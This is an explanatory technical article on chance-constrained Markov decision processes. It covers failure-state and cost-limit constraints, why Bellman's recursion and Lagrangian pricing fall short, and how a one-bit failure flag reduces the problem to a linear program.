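# Chance-constrained Markov decision processes: why optimal policies need memory and when they are hard to compute

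## Decision processes, policies and two meanings of failure

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a sequence of choices whose outcomes are partly random. A chance-constrained MDP adds a limit on risk. The planner looks for the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest average reward while keeping the probability of failure over a whole run at or below a fixed bound δ. This problem arises in planning for systems such as planetary rovers, autonomous cars and water reservoirs.

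A chance-constrained MDP is harder to solve than an ordinary MDP because the best rule may have to remember part of the past, and finding it can take an impractical amount of computation. The severity of each difficulty depends on what counts as failure, and the literature uses the same name for two kinds. Failure can mean entering a forbidden state, such as the foot of a cliff. It can also mean exceeding a limit on total cost, as when a drive to the airport takes longer than the time left before the flight.

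### States, actions and policies

A finite-horizon MDP has a finite set of states and a finite set of actions. It starts in a known state and ends after T actions, where T is the horizon. If the planner takes action a in state s, it collects a reward r(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The process is called "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action.

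A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the time step, and it is stationary if it doesn't depend on the time step. A history-dependent policy may also use all the earlier states, actions, rewards and costs the planner has observed. History-dependent policies can far outnumber Markov policies. With two states, two actions and ten steps from a fixed start, a deterministic Markov policy specifies an action for each of 19 combinations of time and state, so there are 2^19 such policies, about half a million. A deterministic policy that uses the whole sequence of states specifies an action for each of 1,023 sequences, so there are 2^1023 such policies.

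A deterministic policy specifies one action for each situation, while a randomized policy assigns a probability to each action and draws afresh at every step. A mixed policy randomizes only once, by drawing a deterministic policy before the run starts and following it throughout. *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies* (Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues, 2023) relies on an older result that randomized and mixed policies can attain the same combinations of expected reward and failure probability when the policies may depend on history.

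### Bellman's recursion

The standard method for an MDP without constraints works backwards from the end. Write V(t, s) for the largest expected reward that the planner can still collect from state s at time t. At the end nothing is left, so V(T, s) = 0. Before that,

V(t, s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ p(s′ | s, a) · V(t+1, s′) ],

where the sum runs over all next states s′. This is Bellman's recursion, also known as dynamic programming.

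Suppose a rover has two actions left and stands on a plain. There it can survey, which earns 2 and leaves it on the plain, or climb towards the rim of a cliff, which earns nothing and succeeds with probability 0.8 (otherwise the rover is still on the plain). On the rim it can drill for a reward of 5 or take photographs for a reward of 3, and either way it stays there. With one action left, the best choices are plain:

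V(1, plain) = max(2, 0) = 2

V(1, rim) = max(5, 3) = 5

One step earlier, surveying is worth 2 + 2 = 4 and climbing is worth 0.8 · 5 + 0.2 · 2 = 4.4, so the rover should climb first. It should then drill if it has reached the rim and survey if it has not. This policy is Markov but not stationary, because the best action on the plain is to climb at the first step and to survey at the second.

The recursion could compare a few numbers without listing any policies because the best continuation from a given state and time is the same however the process got there. For the same reason, neither memory nor randomization helps here. Schmid and colleagues recall that the deterministic Markov policy the recursion produces is optimal even among all randomized history-dependent policies.

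### A limit on the average

The mildest way to add a constraint is to bound an expectation. Each action now also has a cost c(s, a), and the planner maximizes expected reward subject to

E[ c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ] ≤ B.

This is an expectation-constrained MDP, which most of the literature simply calls a constrained MDP. Suppose drilling uses one unit of battery charge, nothing else uses any, and expected use may not exceed 0.5. Climbing and then drilling uses 0.8 on average, which is over the limit. The best deterministic policy within the limit surveys twice and earns 4. A better randomized policy climbs with probability 0.625, drilling if it reaches the rim, and surveys twice with probability 0.375. Its expected use is exactly 0.5 and its expected reward is 0.625 · 4.4 + 0.375 · 4 = 4.25.

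If the planner accepts randomized policies, linear programming (the optimization of a linear function under linear constraints) solves this problem in polynomial time. The unknowns are the probabilities of being in state s at time t and taking action a, and both the expected reward and the expected cost are linear in them. Xu and Mannor (2011), in *Probabilistic Goal Markov Decision Processes*, note in passing that there is always an optimal randomized policy that is Markov, so the planner again needs to know only the current state and the time.

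But a bound on the average does little to limit what happens in any single run. Khonji (2023), in *A Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Scheme for Constrained MDPs*, describes an application in which a drone should cover as much ground as possible within its battery capacity. A limit on expected consumption allows many flights to run out of charge if others return with plenty left. Controlling the risk on an individual flight requires a limit on the probability of running out.

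### Two failure events

The first kind of constraint concerns where the process goes. Let F be a set of forbidden states. A failure-state constraint requires

P( s_t is in F for some t from 0 to T ) ≤ δ.

Khonji illustrates it with a rover exploring a grid in which some squares, such as a cliff, end in failure. In his formulation, each state has its own probability of failure, and a forbidden state has probability 1. In the example above, suppose that drilling on the rim sends the rover over the edge with probability 0.1, after it has collected its reward. The policy that climbs and drills then fails with probability 0.8 · 0.1 = 0.08. The rewards are unchanged, so the ordinary recursion still selects that policy, but a planner with δ = 0.05 has to reject it.

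Space missions have used limits of this kind. *Chance-Constrained Dynamic Programming with Application to Risk-Aware Robotic Space Exploration* (Ono, Pavone and colleagues, 2014) reports that ground operators of the Mars Exploration Rovers decided whether to correct the trajectory before atmospheric entry by comparing the probability of a safe landing with a threshold. The threshold was 91% for Spirit and 96% for Opportunity, so δ was 9% and 4% respectively. Ono and colleagues point out that the people responsible for a mission usually want an explicit bound on the probability of failure. An alternative is to leave the problem unconstrained and subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the vehicle crashes, but the size of that penalty is arbitrary.

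A cost-limit constraint concerns what the process adds up to:

P( c(s₀, a₀) + … + c(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) > B ) ≤ δ.

Xu and Mannor give the everyday example of driving to the airport shortly before a flight, when the time on each stretch of road is random. Suppose the motorway takes 30 minutes nine times in ten and 90 minutes otherwise, an average of 36, while the road through town always takes 40. If the flight can be caught only by arriving within an hour, a driver who minimizes expected time takes the motorway and misses one flight in ten, so a driver with δ = 0.05 goes through town instead. Xu and Mannor write the condition as a reward that must reach a target V with probability at least α. Counting rewards as negative costs and setting B = −V and δ = 1 − α converts their form into the one above.

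A planner can replace the chance constraint with a limit on the expected total, but this can rule out safe policies. For costs that are never negative, Markov's inequality guarantees that P(total > B) is at most E[total]/B, so keeping the expected total below δB satisfies the chance constraint, and linear programming applies again. For the drive to the airport, δB is three minutes, and this limit rules out the road through town although that road never makes anyone late. Khonji says the value of such conservative replacements can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum.

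If each visit to a forbidden state costs 1, everything else costs 0, and B = 0, then the total cost exceeds the limit exactly when the run has entered F at least once. A failure-state constraint is therefore a simple cost-limit constraint that depends only on whether the total is still zero. This is why a policy can handle forbidden states by remembering one bit, but needs to track the running cost for a general cost limit.

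Authors still use "chance-constrained MDP" for both problems. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) uses the name for limits on accumulated discounted costs over an infinite horizon, with a separate budget and δ for each cost. In *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026), a "joint chance constrained MDP" bounds the probability of leaving a safe set. Xu and Mannor's work belongs with the first paper and Khonji's with the second. A claim such as "chance-constrained MDPs are NP-hard" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which event is meant and which class of policies the planner may choose from.

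### The whole run or each step

Both constraints above bound a single probability for the entire run, judged from the start. Control engineers call this a joint chance constraint. The alternative, bounding the probability of being in a forbidden state separately at each time step, is much weaker. If the risk is 1% at each of 100 steps and failures at different steps are independent, the run fails with probability 1 − 0.99^100, about 63%. Without independence, this probability can range from 1%, when the same runs fail at every step, to 100%, when each run fails at exactly one step.

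Schmid and colleagues argue that for a finite task, a guarantee on the whole trajectory is generally more meaningful than a bound on each step. Per-step bounds are common in infinite-horizon problems because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe forever is zero, so no policy could satisfy a joint constraint.

Boole's inequality bounds the probability of at least one of several events by the sum of their probabilities, so if the per-step risks add up to no more than δ, the whole-run risk is at most δ. Ono and colleagues base their method on this, replacing the joint constraint with a bound on the expected number of steps spent in forbidden states. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the same step as one of the approximations that most earlier work uses to avoid the joint constraint.

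Ono and colleagues call the loss from summing the risks of each step very small in practice. If failures are independent, the loss is of order δ². For example, when a summed risk of 5% is spread over many steps, the true risk is about 4.9%. Schmid and colleagues describe the same inequality as conservative, especially over long horizons. Both judgements can be right, because the approximation is good when failures are rare and brief but poor when a failure lasts. Suppose a rover has a 2% chance of falling and, if it falls, lies at the foot of the cliff for ten steps. The sum counts all ten steps and comes to 20%, ten times the real risk.

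For cost limits, the corresponding variant applies to the running total as well as the final one. McMahan (2025), in *Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, defines an "anytime" chance constraint that requires P(cost up to time t > B) ≤ δ for every t. When costs cannot be negative, this is equivalent to constraining only the final total, because a total that has passed B stays above it. The difference matters when costs can be negative, as with a battery that recharges on the way and can be empty at noon but have charge to spare by evening.

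### Where chance constraints came from

Chance constraints are older than their use in MDPs. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958), in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents*, studied how to schedule heating-oil production when weather and demand are uncertain and a refiner has to keep minimum supplies in store. The name appeared the next year in Charnes and Cooper's *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959), which presented the approach as a tool for planning over time, with decision rules that act in sequence. Their later paper *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (1963) states the principle that the planner may violate constraints, up to specified probabilities.

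The early models set a separate bound on the probability of violating each constraint. Hillier (1966) presents them this way in *Chance-Constrained Programming with 0-1 or Bounded Decision Variables*, but adds in a footnote that a single bound on the probability of satisfying all the constraints may be more suitable when they depend strongly on one another, though it is less tractable. Miller and Wagner (1965) had just analysed that version in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*. Both kinds of bound were therefore known before anyone formulated such a problem for a rover.

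Meanwhile Derman and Klein (1965), in *Some Remarks on Finite Horizon Markovian Decision Models*, showed that linear programming can solve finite-horizon Markov decision problems with many side constraints, which dynamic programming does not handle easily. The two lines of research met in the 1970s, partly in the management of water reservoirs. White (1974), in *Dynamic Programming and Probabilistic Constraints*, placed limits on the probabilities of entering specific states. He found that a method based on Lagrange multipliers, which move a constraint into the objective as a weighted term, could leave gaps between the constraint levels it reached, and that mixed policies fill them. As late as 2011, Xu and Mannor wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody had yet studied the cost-limit version for finite-horizon or discounted MDPs.

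### Hard problems and the knapsack

The remaining terms come from complexity theory. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, measured in digits. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no NP-hard problem has a polynomial-time algorithm, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so particular instances may still be easy.

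The knapsack problem is the standard example, and several of the hardness results for chance-constrained MDPs use it. The problem is to choose from a set of items, each with a value and a weight, so that the total value is as large as possible and the total weight does not exceed the knapsack's capacity. For example, suppose the capacity is 5 and there are three items with values 6, 10 and 12 and weights 1, 2 and 3. All three together weigh 6, so they don't fit. The best choice is the second and third, with a total value of 22.

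Trying every subset is practical for three items but not for a hundred. A better method fills in a table whose entry f(i, w) is the best value that the first i items can give within capacity w. Leaving item i out gives f(i−1, w). Including it, if it fits, gives its value plus f(i−1, w − weight of i). The entry is the larger of the two.

| Items available | w = 0 | w = 1 | w = 2 | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
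|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| first | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| first and second | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| all three | 0 | 6 | 10 | 16 | 18 | 22 |

The last entry compares 16, without the third item, with 12 + f(2, 2) = 12 + 10 = 22.

The table has one column for each whole number up to the capacity. That is fine for a capacity of 5, but a thirty-digit capacity needs up to 10^30 columns. Such an algorithm runs in pseudo-polynomial time, meaning that its running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers but can be exponential in their number of digits. So the knapsack problem is routine to solve when the numbers are small, even though it is NP-hard.

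The difficulty comes from having to take each item whole. In the fractional version, the planner may cut items, so it can simply pack them in order of value per unit of weight, here 6, 5 and 4. The first two items use 3 units of capacity. Two thirds of the third item fills the remaining 2 units and adds 8, for a total value of 24. Randomization similarly lets the planner use part of a policy. The rover climbed with probability 0.625 because climbing with certainty would have exceeded the risk limit.

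When an exact answer is too hard to compute, the next best option is an approximation with a guarantee. A fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS) takes a problem and a number ε > 0 and returns a solution that satisfies every constraint and attains at least 1 − ε times the optimal value, in time polynomial in the input length and in 1/ε. In the three-item example, with ε = 0.2, a solution must be worth at least 17.6, so the first and third items, worth 18 together, would be acceptable. With ε = 0.1, only the optimal solution would be acceptable.

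An FPTAS must still return a solution that satisfies the constraint, and for some constrained MDPs finding any such solution is NP-hard. A bicriteria approximation relaxes the constraint as well as the objective. In McMahan's definition, an (α, β)-additive algorithm either returns a policy whose value is at most α below the optimum and whose cost is at most β above the budget, or correctly reports that no policy meets the original constraint. A (0, 1)-additive algorithm for the knapsack could pack all three items, with weight 6 and value 28, which beats the true optimum because it exceeds the weight limit. For a cost-limit constraint, both the limit B and the allowed probability δ can be relaxed. McMahan guarantees that the total exceeds B + ε with probability at most δ + ε.

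## Why Bellman's recursion fails on the original states

Bellman's recursion (backward induction) gives the right answer only when the planner's criterion meets three conditions. The value of a plan must split into a part earned now and a part earned later. The best way to continue from a state must depend only on that state and the time, not on how the run got there or where else it might have gone. And switching to a better continuation must never make the whole plan worse.

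Expected total reward meets all three. A plan's value includes the value of its continuation at state s, multiplied by the probability of reaching s, so a better continuation can only raise the total. A policy that is optimal from the start is therefore also optimal from every state it can reach. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) describes this idea as almost an axiom of the field.

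A planner who only wanted to minimize the probability of failure could also work backwards, using the execution risk R(t, s) in place of V. R(t, s) is the probability that a run in state s at time t will fail under a given policy. It equals 1 if s is forbidden. If s is allowed, it is 0 at the end of the run and otherwise the average of R(t+1, s′) over the next states s′.

The trouble starts when the planner maximizes reward subject to a bound on risk. Seen from the start, the risk of the whole run is

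P(failure) = P(failure before t) + Σ P(s_t = s, no failure before t) · R(t, s),

where the sum runs over all states s. The constraint limits this total and says nothing about any single term. How much risk a continuation from s may carry therefore depends on how likely the run is to reach s and on the risk everywhere else, so the best continuation no longer depends on s and t alone. A continuation that earns more can also push the total above δ, so an improvement in one place can make the whole plan inadmissible.

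### An action that depends on a branch not taken

Suppose a run reaches state z with probability q and otherwise ends safely. At z, a risky action gives a reward of 1 and fails with probability 0.2, while a safe action gives no reward and never fails. Either action ends the run. If the policy takes the risky action at z with probability x, the expected reward is qx and the whole run fails with probability 0.2qx. With an allowed failure probability of δ = 0.1, the constraint is qx ≤ 0.5.

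With q = 0.4, the planner can always take the risky action, for a total risk of 0.08. With q = 0.8, always taking it would raise the total risk to 0.16, so the planner may take it only with probability 0.625, which earns 0.5 on average.

State z has the same actions, payments and chances of failure in both problems. Backward induction chooses the action at z before accounting for how the run gets there, so it chooses the same action in both problems, and that action is wrong in at least one of them. The correct action at z also depends on the probability of the other branch, on which the run ends safely, even though that branch is no longer possible once the run is at z.

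A planner who reached z and solved the problem again with δ = 0.1 would take the risky action with probability 0.5. This is too cautious in both cases and differs from the original plan. A plan is time-inconsistent if the planner would want to revise it along the way with no new information beyond the current state. *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems* (2010) shows that adding a probability constraint on the final state makes an otherwise ordinary control problem time-inconsistent.

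The dependence on q can have odd results. If q is 0.1 or less, the policy can satisfy the constraint even if it takes an action at z that is certain to fail. Chong and colleagues illustrate the same point with a lottery. A person wants to limit the expected share of time spent broke and, after an unlikely win, can either save the money or squander it. If the chance of winning is below 1 in 11, the optimal plan is to squander the winnings, because such a rare event barely affects the expected share.

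### Haviv's example

Bellman's principle can fail even when the constraint doesn't involve a probability of failure. Before most of the work on chance-constrained MDPs, Haviv (1996) showed in *On constrained Markov decision processes* that a limit on the expected frequency of visits to certain states can make the only optimal policy one that violates the principle.

Chong and colleagues reproduce his example with numbers. The process runs forever, and on average it may spend at most 12.5% of its time in bad states. From the start x, it moves with probability 0.5 into a region it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to y, the only state with a choice. Action a leads to a region that pays $10 per step, and action b leads to one that pays $20 per step but where the process spends 10% of its time in bad states.

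From x, choosing b at y gives an average risk of 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5 · 0.1 = 0.15, which is over the limit, so the policy has to choose a. A process that started at y could choose b, since its risk of 0.1 is within the limit. The optimal policy from x is therefore not optimal from y, although it passes through y half the time. The other branch here is risky, so the policy can take less risk at y, whereas in the example with z the other branch was safe and the policy could take more.

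Chong and colleagues recover a form of Bellman's principle by changing the limit. If w is the share of time in bad states after y, the constraint is 0.5 · 0.2 + 0.5w ≤ 0.125, or w ≤ 0.05. With this tighter limit, a is the right choice at y as well. In the example with z, the same calculation allows a risk of δ/q at z, which is 0.25 when q = 0.4 and 0.125 when q = 0.8. The risky action has a risk of 0.2, so the policy can always take it when q = 0.4, but only with probability 0.125/0.2 = 0.625 when q = 0.8.

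This explains why the optimal policy is right at y, but it doesn't provide a method for finding that policy. The adjusted limit depends on how much risk the optimal policy takes on the other branches, which in a larger problem the planner doesn't know until the whole problem is solved. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) avoids this difficulty by solving a family of problems, one for each combination of state and constraint level, and tests the approach on a dam with a probability constraint on its final state. The remaining risk budget, discussed later, uses the same idea.

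Haviv preferred to constrain every individual run instead of the average, which removes the conflict between x and y. But no policy satisfies such a constraint in his own example, because half the runs end up in the region with 20% bad states under any policy. Chong and colleagues conclude that a constraint should cover only what the planner's decisions can affect. At y, the planner would then ignore the region that the process has already avoided, and b would be the right choice. This may better express what some planners want, but it gives up the bound on the whole run.

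### The recursion can fail when no memory is needed

The literature often conflates the claim that dynamic programming fails on the original states with the claim that the optimal policy has to depend on history. Schmid and colleagues, for example, write in a single sentence of their abstract that joint chance constraints make standard dynamic programming inapplicable and call for non-Markovian policies. Both claims are true of the problems they study, in which a run continues after it has failed, but in other problems dynamic programming can fail on the original states even when the optimal policy doesn't have to depend on history.

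The example with z shows this, because for every q the optimal policy depends only on the run being at z and is therefore Markov, yet the recursion on the states cannot find it. A linear program can find it. Let y be the probability that the run reaches z and takes the risky action there. The program maximizes y subject to 0.2y ≤ 0.1 and 0 ≤ y ≤ q, and the solution is the smaller of q and 0.5. It works because it handles all the states together and includes q in its constraints.

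Whenever failure ends the run, each run can enter the forbidden set at most once, so the probability of failure equals the expected number of entries. This turns the problem into an expectation-constrained MDP, which always has an optimal randomized Markov policy.

*Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Problems* (Omidi, Begum and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar argument for reaching a goal while avoiding a forbidden set, with no time limit. For any policy, however much history it uses, some Markov policy gives every state-action pair the same probability at every time. If the process can never leave the goal or the forbidden set, the probability of having entered either one by time k equals the probability of being in it at time k. The two policies therefore have the same chances of success and failure.

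A Markov policy may still need to depend on time. In an example by Omidi and colleagues, the available actions in a state are to wait or to make an attempt. An attempt leaves the process in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise moves it to the goal or the forbidden set. Suppose one in ten of these exits leads to the forbidden set, and the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.09. A stationary policy that makes attempts with any positive probability eventually exits and so fails with probability 0.1, which exceeds δ. The only admissible stationary policy waits forever and never reaches the goal.

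A better policy randomizes once at the start. With probability 0.9 it keeps making attempts until the process leaves, and with probability 0.1 it waits forever. It fails with probability 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 and reaches the goal with probability 0.9 · 0.9 = 0.81. This policy has to remember the result of the initial draw. An equivalent Markov policy avoids this by making an attempt after t steps with probability 0.9^(t+1) / (0.9^(t+1) + 0.1), which starts at 0.9 and falls to about one half after twenty steps. By changing the numbers, Omidi and colleagues bring the gap between the best stationary policy and the best Markov policy as close to 1 as they like.

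### Imposing the bound at every state

One way to keep the original states is to require the execution risk to be at most δ at every state the run can reach. This satisfies the original constraint, because the start is one of those states, but it can be much stricter than necessary. In the example with z, it limits the risky action to a probability of 0.5, so the expected reward falls from 0.4 to 0.2 when q = 0.4, and from 0.5 to 0.4 when q = 0.8. If the risky action were the only one available at z and q were 0.4, no policy would meet the stricter requirement, although the risk of the whole run would be only 0.08.

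The stricter requirement does not make the recursion valid either. Suppose an earlier action fails with probability 0.05 and otherwise leads to z. Working backwards, the recursion would first choose the best admissible continuation at z, which carries a risk of 0.1. The earlier action would then have a total risk of 0.05 + 0.95 · 0.1 = 0.145, so the recursion would reject it. Yet the earlier action is admissible if the policy takes the risky action at z with probability 0.26 or less.

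### A price on failure

Another approach replaces the limit with a price. The planner maximizes

E[total reward] − λ · P(failure)

for some λ ≥ 0, without any constraint, and adjusts λ until the risk is acceptable. This is the method of Lagrange multipliers that White applied to MDPs in the 1970s. If failure ends the run, the price is an ordinary payment at the moment of failure, and the recursion works.

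At z, the risky action is now worth 1 − 0.2λ and the safe action is worth 0, so the recursion selects the risky action when λ < 5 and the safe one when λ > 5, regardless of q. The table gives the results.

| Policy at z | Reward and risk, q = 0.4 | Reward and risk, q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal within δ = 0.1 | 0.4 and 0.08 | 0.5 and 0.10 |
| δ imposed at z itself | 0.2 and 0.04 | 0.4 and 0.08 |
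| Price below 5 | 0.4 and 0.08 | 0.8 and 0.16 |
| Price above 5 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

For q = 0.4, any multiplier λ below 5 gives the optimal policy, but for q = 0.8 no multiplier does. In that case, a λ below 5 gives too much risk and a λ above 5 gives no reward. At λ = 5 the two actions have equal value, so the recursion does not determine the required probability, 0.625. The planner has to find it in a separate step, by mixing the policies for λ just below and just above 5 until the total risk is exactly δ.

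The multiplier λ still gives the right value. For each λ ≥ 0, the maximum of E[total reward] − λ · (P(failure) − δ) is an upper bound on the expected reward of any admissible policy. With q = 0.8, this bound is 0.8 − 0.06λ for λ up to 5 and 0.1λ for larger λ. Its minimum is 0.5, at λ = 5, which the optimal randomized policy achieves. The best admissible deterministic policy achieves 0. This difference is a duality gap, and Schmid and colleagues prove that it disappears when the planner may mix policies, provided the state also records whether the run has failed.

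Wang and Gros (2022), in *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming*, give a condition under which a recursion on the original states remains valid. Let V be the probability that the rest of the run stays safe, and let the planner add a penalty ζ(V) to the expected cost. The recursion works if

ζ(E[V]) = E[ζ(V)],

that is, if the penalty for the average safety of the next states equals their average penalty. Wang and Gros show that this holds when ζ is a constant plus a multiple of V, and they suggest that it may hold only then. A price of λ on failure gives ζ(V) = λ(1 − V), which has this form.

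A strict limit does not, because it corresponds to a penalty of 0 when V is at least 1 − δ and an infinite penalty otherwise. In the example with q = 0.4 and the risky action at z, the run is safe with probability 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.8 = 0.92, so the penalty at the start is 0. But the probability of safety at z is only 0.8, which carries an infinite penalty, so the average penalty over the two branches is also infinite. A recursion that adds up penalties state by state would therefore reject an admissible plan.

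To handle the strict limit, Wang and Gros extend the state with a function that gives, for every state, the probability of being there without having failed. At z its value is q, which the ordinary recursion lacks. This extension requires considerable computation because the planner has to solve the problem for every possible function. The function also depends on what the policy does in all states, so the planner cannot choose the action for one state in isolation. The paper's only worked example has two steps and one dimension, and it updates the function as though the same action applied in every state, so it does not test policies that respond to the state.

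### Replacing the probability of a union by a sum

The Lagrangian method has another problem when a run continues after a failure. The planner should apply the penalty λ once per failed run, but it may be unable to tell from the current state whether the run has already failed. Ono and colleagues avoid this by applying λ at every step the run spends in a forbidden state. Bellman's recursion can handle a per-step penalty, but the constraint then limits the sum of the risks at each step, which by Boole's inequality is never below the probability that the run ever fails.

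Their algorithm minimizes a cost and searches for the right price as follows.

1. It solves the problem with λ = 0. If the summed risk of that policy is at most δ, the policy is already optimal.
2. It finds the smallest summed risk that any policy can achieve. If this exceeds δ, the algorithm reports that the problem has no solution.
3. Otherwise it keeps two prices, one too low to satisfy the limit and one high enough, and narrows the interval between them with Brent's method, a root-finding procedure at least as fast as repeated halving. Each trial price takes one run of the ordinary recursion.
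4. It stops when the width of the interval, multiplied by the unused risk at the upper price, falls below a chosen tolerance, and returns the policy for the upper price.

The search works because a higher price never leads to more summed risk. Ono and colleagues also bound the error. If the policy for price λ has summed risk r, it minimizes cost plus λ times risk, so any other policy with risk at most δ can cost at most λ(δ − r) less, which is the price multiplied by the unused risk. In the example with q = 0.8, a price just above 5 leaves the whole risk limit of 0.1 unused, which gives a bound of 0.5. The resulting policy costs exactly that much more than the optimal randomized policy.

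In a simulated Mars landing with four million states per step, the objective was to minimise the distance a rover would have to drive after touchdown to visit its scientific targets. With a risk limit of 0.1%, the algorithm returned a policy with a risk of only 0.016%, because near λ = 800 the best landing site switches from one target to another and no value of λ gives a risk in between. Using the other 0.084% could have shortened the expected drive of about 645 metres by at most λ times the unused risk, or 801 × 0.00084 ≈ 0.67 metres. This comparison is with the best policy under the summed constraint, so it leaves out any loss from Boole's inequality itself.

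A path-planning experiment by the same group measured the two losses separately. With δ = 10%, the summed risk of the chosen policy was 8.70%, and 8.05% of 10,000 simulated runs failed. The search over risk penalties therefore left 1.3 percentage points of the allowed risk unused, and summing the risks left about 0.65 more.

The second loss grows with the probability of failing more than once. If each of 20 independent steps carries a risk of 0.01, the sum is 0.20, while the true risk is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 0.182. A planner that limits the sum to δ = 0.19 would reject a plan that satisfies the constraint.

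When a failed run stays in the forbidden region, the sum can even be lower for the riskier of two policies. Schmid and colleagues consider a task with three steps. One policy fails with probability 0.1 at the first step and then stays in the forbidden region, so its penalty is 0.3λ. Another fails with probability 0.2 at the last step, for a penalty of 0.2λ. If both policies have the same cost before the penalty, the method selects the one that is twice as likely to fail, and raising λ doesn't change that.

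Schmid and colleagues compared this method with their exact one by simulating a vehicle that moves at constant speed and has to avoid a forbidden area. Both methods produced policies that were safe with probability 0.9, but the average cost was 7,580 with a penalty for each step in the forbidden area and 7,260 with a single penalty. The per-step penalty makes the vehicle leave the forbidden area as quickly as possible, even though the run has already failed. In a second layout, where the lowest-cost states were forbidden and the required safety probability was only 0.6, the costs were 5,822 with the per-step penalty and 4,122 with the single one. In a model of a fishery that had to preserve a minimum stock for 100 steps with probability 0.75, no policy satisfied the summed constraint, but the exact method found a policy that met the safety requirement.

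If every run stops at its first failure, adding up the probabilities of failing at each step gives the exact probability that a run fails. In the 20-step example, the sum is 0.182. But a model that stops there leaves out any rewards, positive or negative, that would follow a failure. To include them and still count failure only once, the policy must depend on whether the run has already failed.

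## Entering a forbidden state: one remembered bit

Suppose failure means entering a set F of forbidden states, and the planner observes every state of the run. An optimal randomized policy then needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the run has already entered F. Adding this bit to the state turns the chance constraint into a limit on an average, which linear programming can handle.

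### The failure flag

The failure flag f is a variable that equals 0 until the run enters F and 1 from then on. If the start is allowed, f₀ = 0, and after each step

f_{t+1} = 1 if f_t = 1 or s_{t+1} is in F, and f_{t+1} = 0 otherwise.

The augmented state (s, f) follows its own MDP. Under action a, it moves from (s, f) to (s′, f′) with probability p(s′ | s, a) if f′ is the value given by the rule, and with probability 0 otherwise. Schmid and colleagues use the opposite flag, which equals 1 while the run is safe.

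At the end, f_T is 1 on failed runs and 0 on all others, so

P(failure) = E[f_T].

The flag can rise only once. Write d(s, f, a) for the probability that it rises at the next step. This is the probability that action a leads from s into F if f = 0, and it is 0 if f = 1. The chance constraint then becomes

E[ d(s₀, f₀, a₀) + … + d(s_{T−1}, f_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ] ≤ δ,

which is the constraint of an expectation-constrained MDP.

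A policy gains nothing by remembering more than the flag. For any policy, however much history it uses, let x_t(s, f, a) be the probability that at time t the run is in state s with flag f and the policy takes action a. Let a second policy take action a with probability x_t(s, f, a) / Σ_b x_t(s, f, b), which depends only on s, f and t. Both policies start with the same distribution over pairs (s, f). If they reach every pair with the same probability at time t, they also take every action there with the same probability, so the same holds at time t + 1. The expected reward and the failure probability depend only on x_t(s, f, a), so the second policy matches the first on both.

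### The linear program

These probabilities are also the unknowns of the linear program. The planner maximizes

Σ r(s, a) · x_t(s, f, a), summed over all t, s, f and a,

subject to

Σ_a x₀(s₀, 0, a) = 1, with x₀ = 0 for every other state and flag,

Σ_a x_{t+1}(s′, f′, a) = Σ_{s,f,a} P(s′, f′ | s, f, a) · x_t(s, f, a) for all s′, f′ and t < T − 1,

Σ d(s, f, a) · x_t(s, f, a) ≤ δ, summed over all t, s, f and a,

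and x_t(s, f, a) ≥ 0 throughout. The first condition fixes the start. The second makes the probability of being in an augmented state equal to the probability of arriving there. The third is the risk limit.

A forbidden state always has flag 1, so there are 2|S| − |F| augmented states and T · |A| · (2|S| − |F|) unknowns. With 100 states, ten of them forbidden, five actions and 50 steps, the program has 47,500 unknowns, 9,500 equations and one risk limit. Without the flag it would have 25,000 unknowns, so the flag less than doubles the number of unknowns.

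A planner can therefore solve the problem with a failure-state constraint in polynomial time if randomized policies are allowed. The running time is polynomial in the numbers of states, actions and steps, and in the number of digits needed to write the probabilities and rewards. The problem is NP-hard if the policy must be deterministic.

The linear program also shows that the policy needs little randomization. If the program has a solution, it has an optimal one at a corner of its feasible region. At a corner, the number of positive unknowns exceeds the number of reachable combinations of state, flag and time by at most one, because the risk limit is the only constraint besides the equations for those combinations. The policy therefore randomizes in at most one combination, between two actions. A run passes through each time step only once, so the planner can make this random choice before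 the run starts. The result is a mixture of two deterministic policies that differ in a single action.

### A case in which the bit matters

Suppose a run first passes through a forbidden state with probability 0.1 and through an ordinary state with probability 0.9. Either way, it arrives at the same state z at the same time. At z, a risky action yields a reward of 1 and enters F with probability 0.5, while a safe action yields no reward and never enters F. The risk bound is δ = 0.1.

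With the flag, the policy can take the risky action on runs that have already failed and the safe action on all others. It earns 1 on one run in ten, so its expected reward is 0.1. The failure probability stays at 0.1 because each run counts as failed at most once. No policy does better, because the first step already uses up the whole risk bound and any risky action on a run that has not failed would exceed it.

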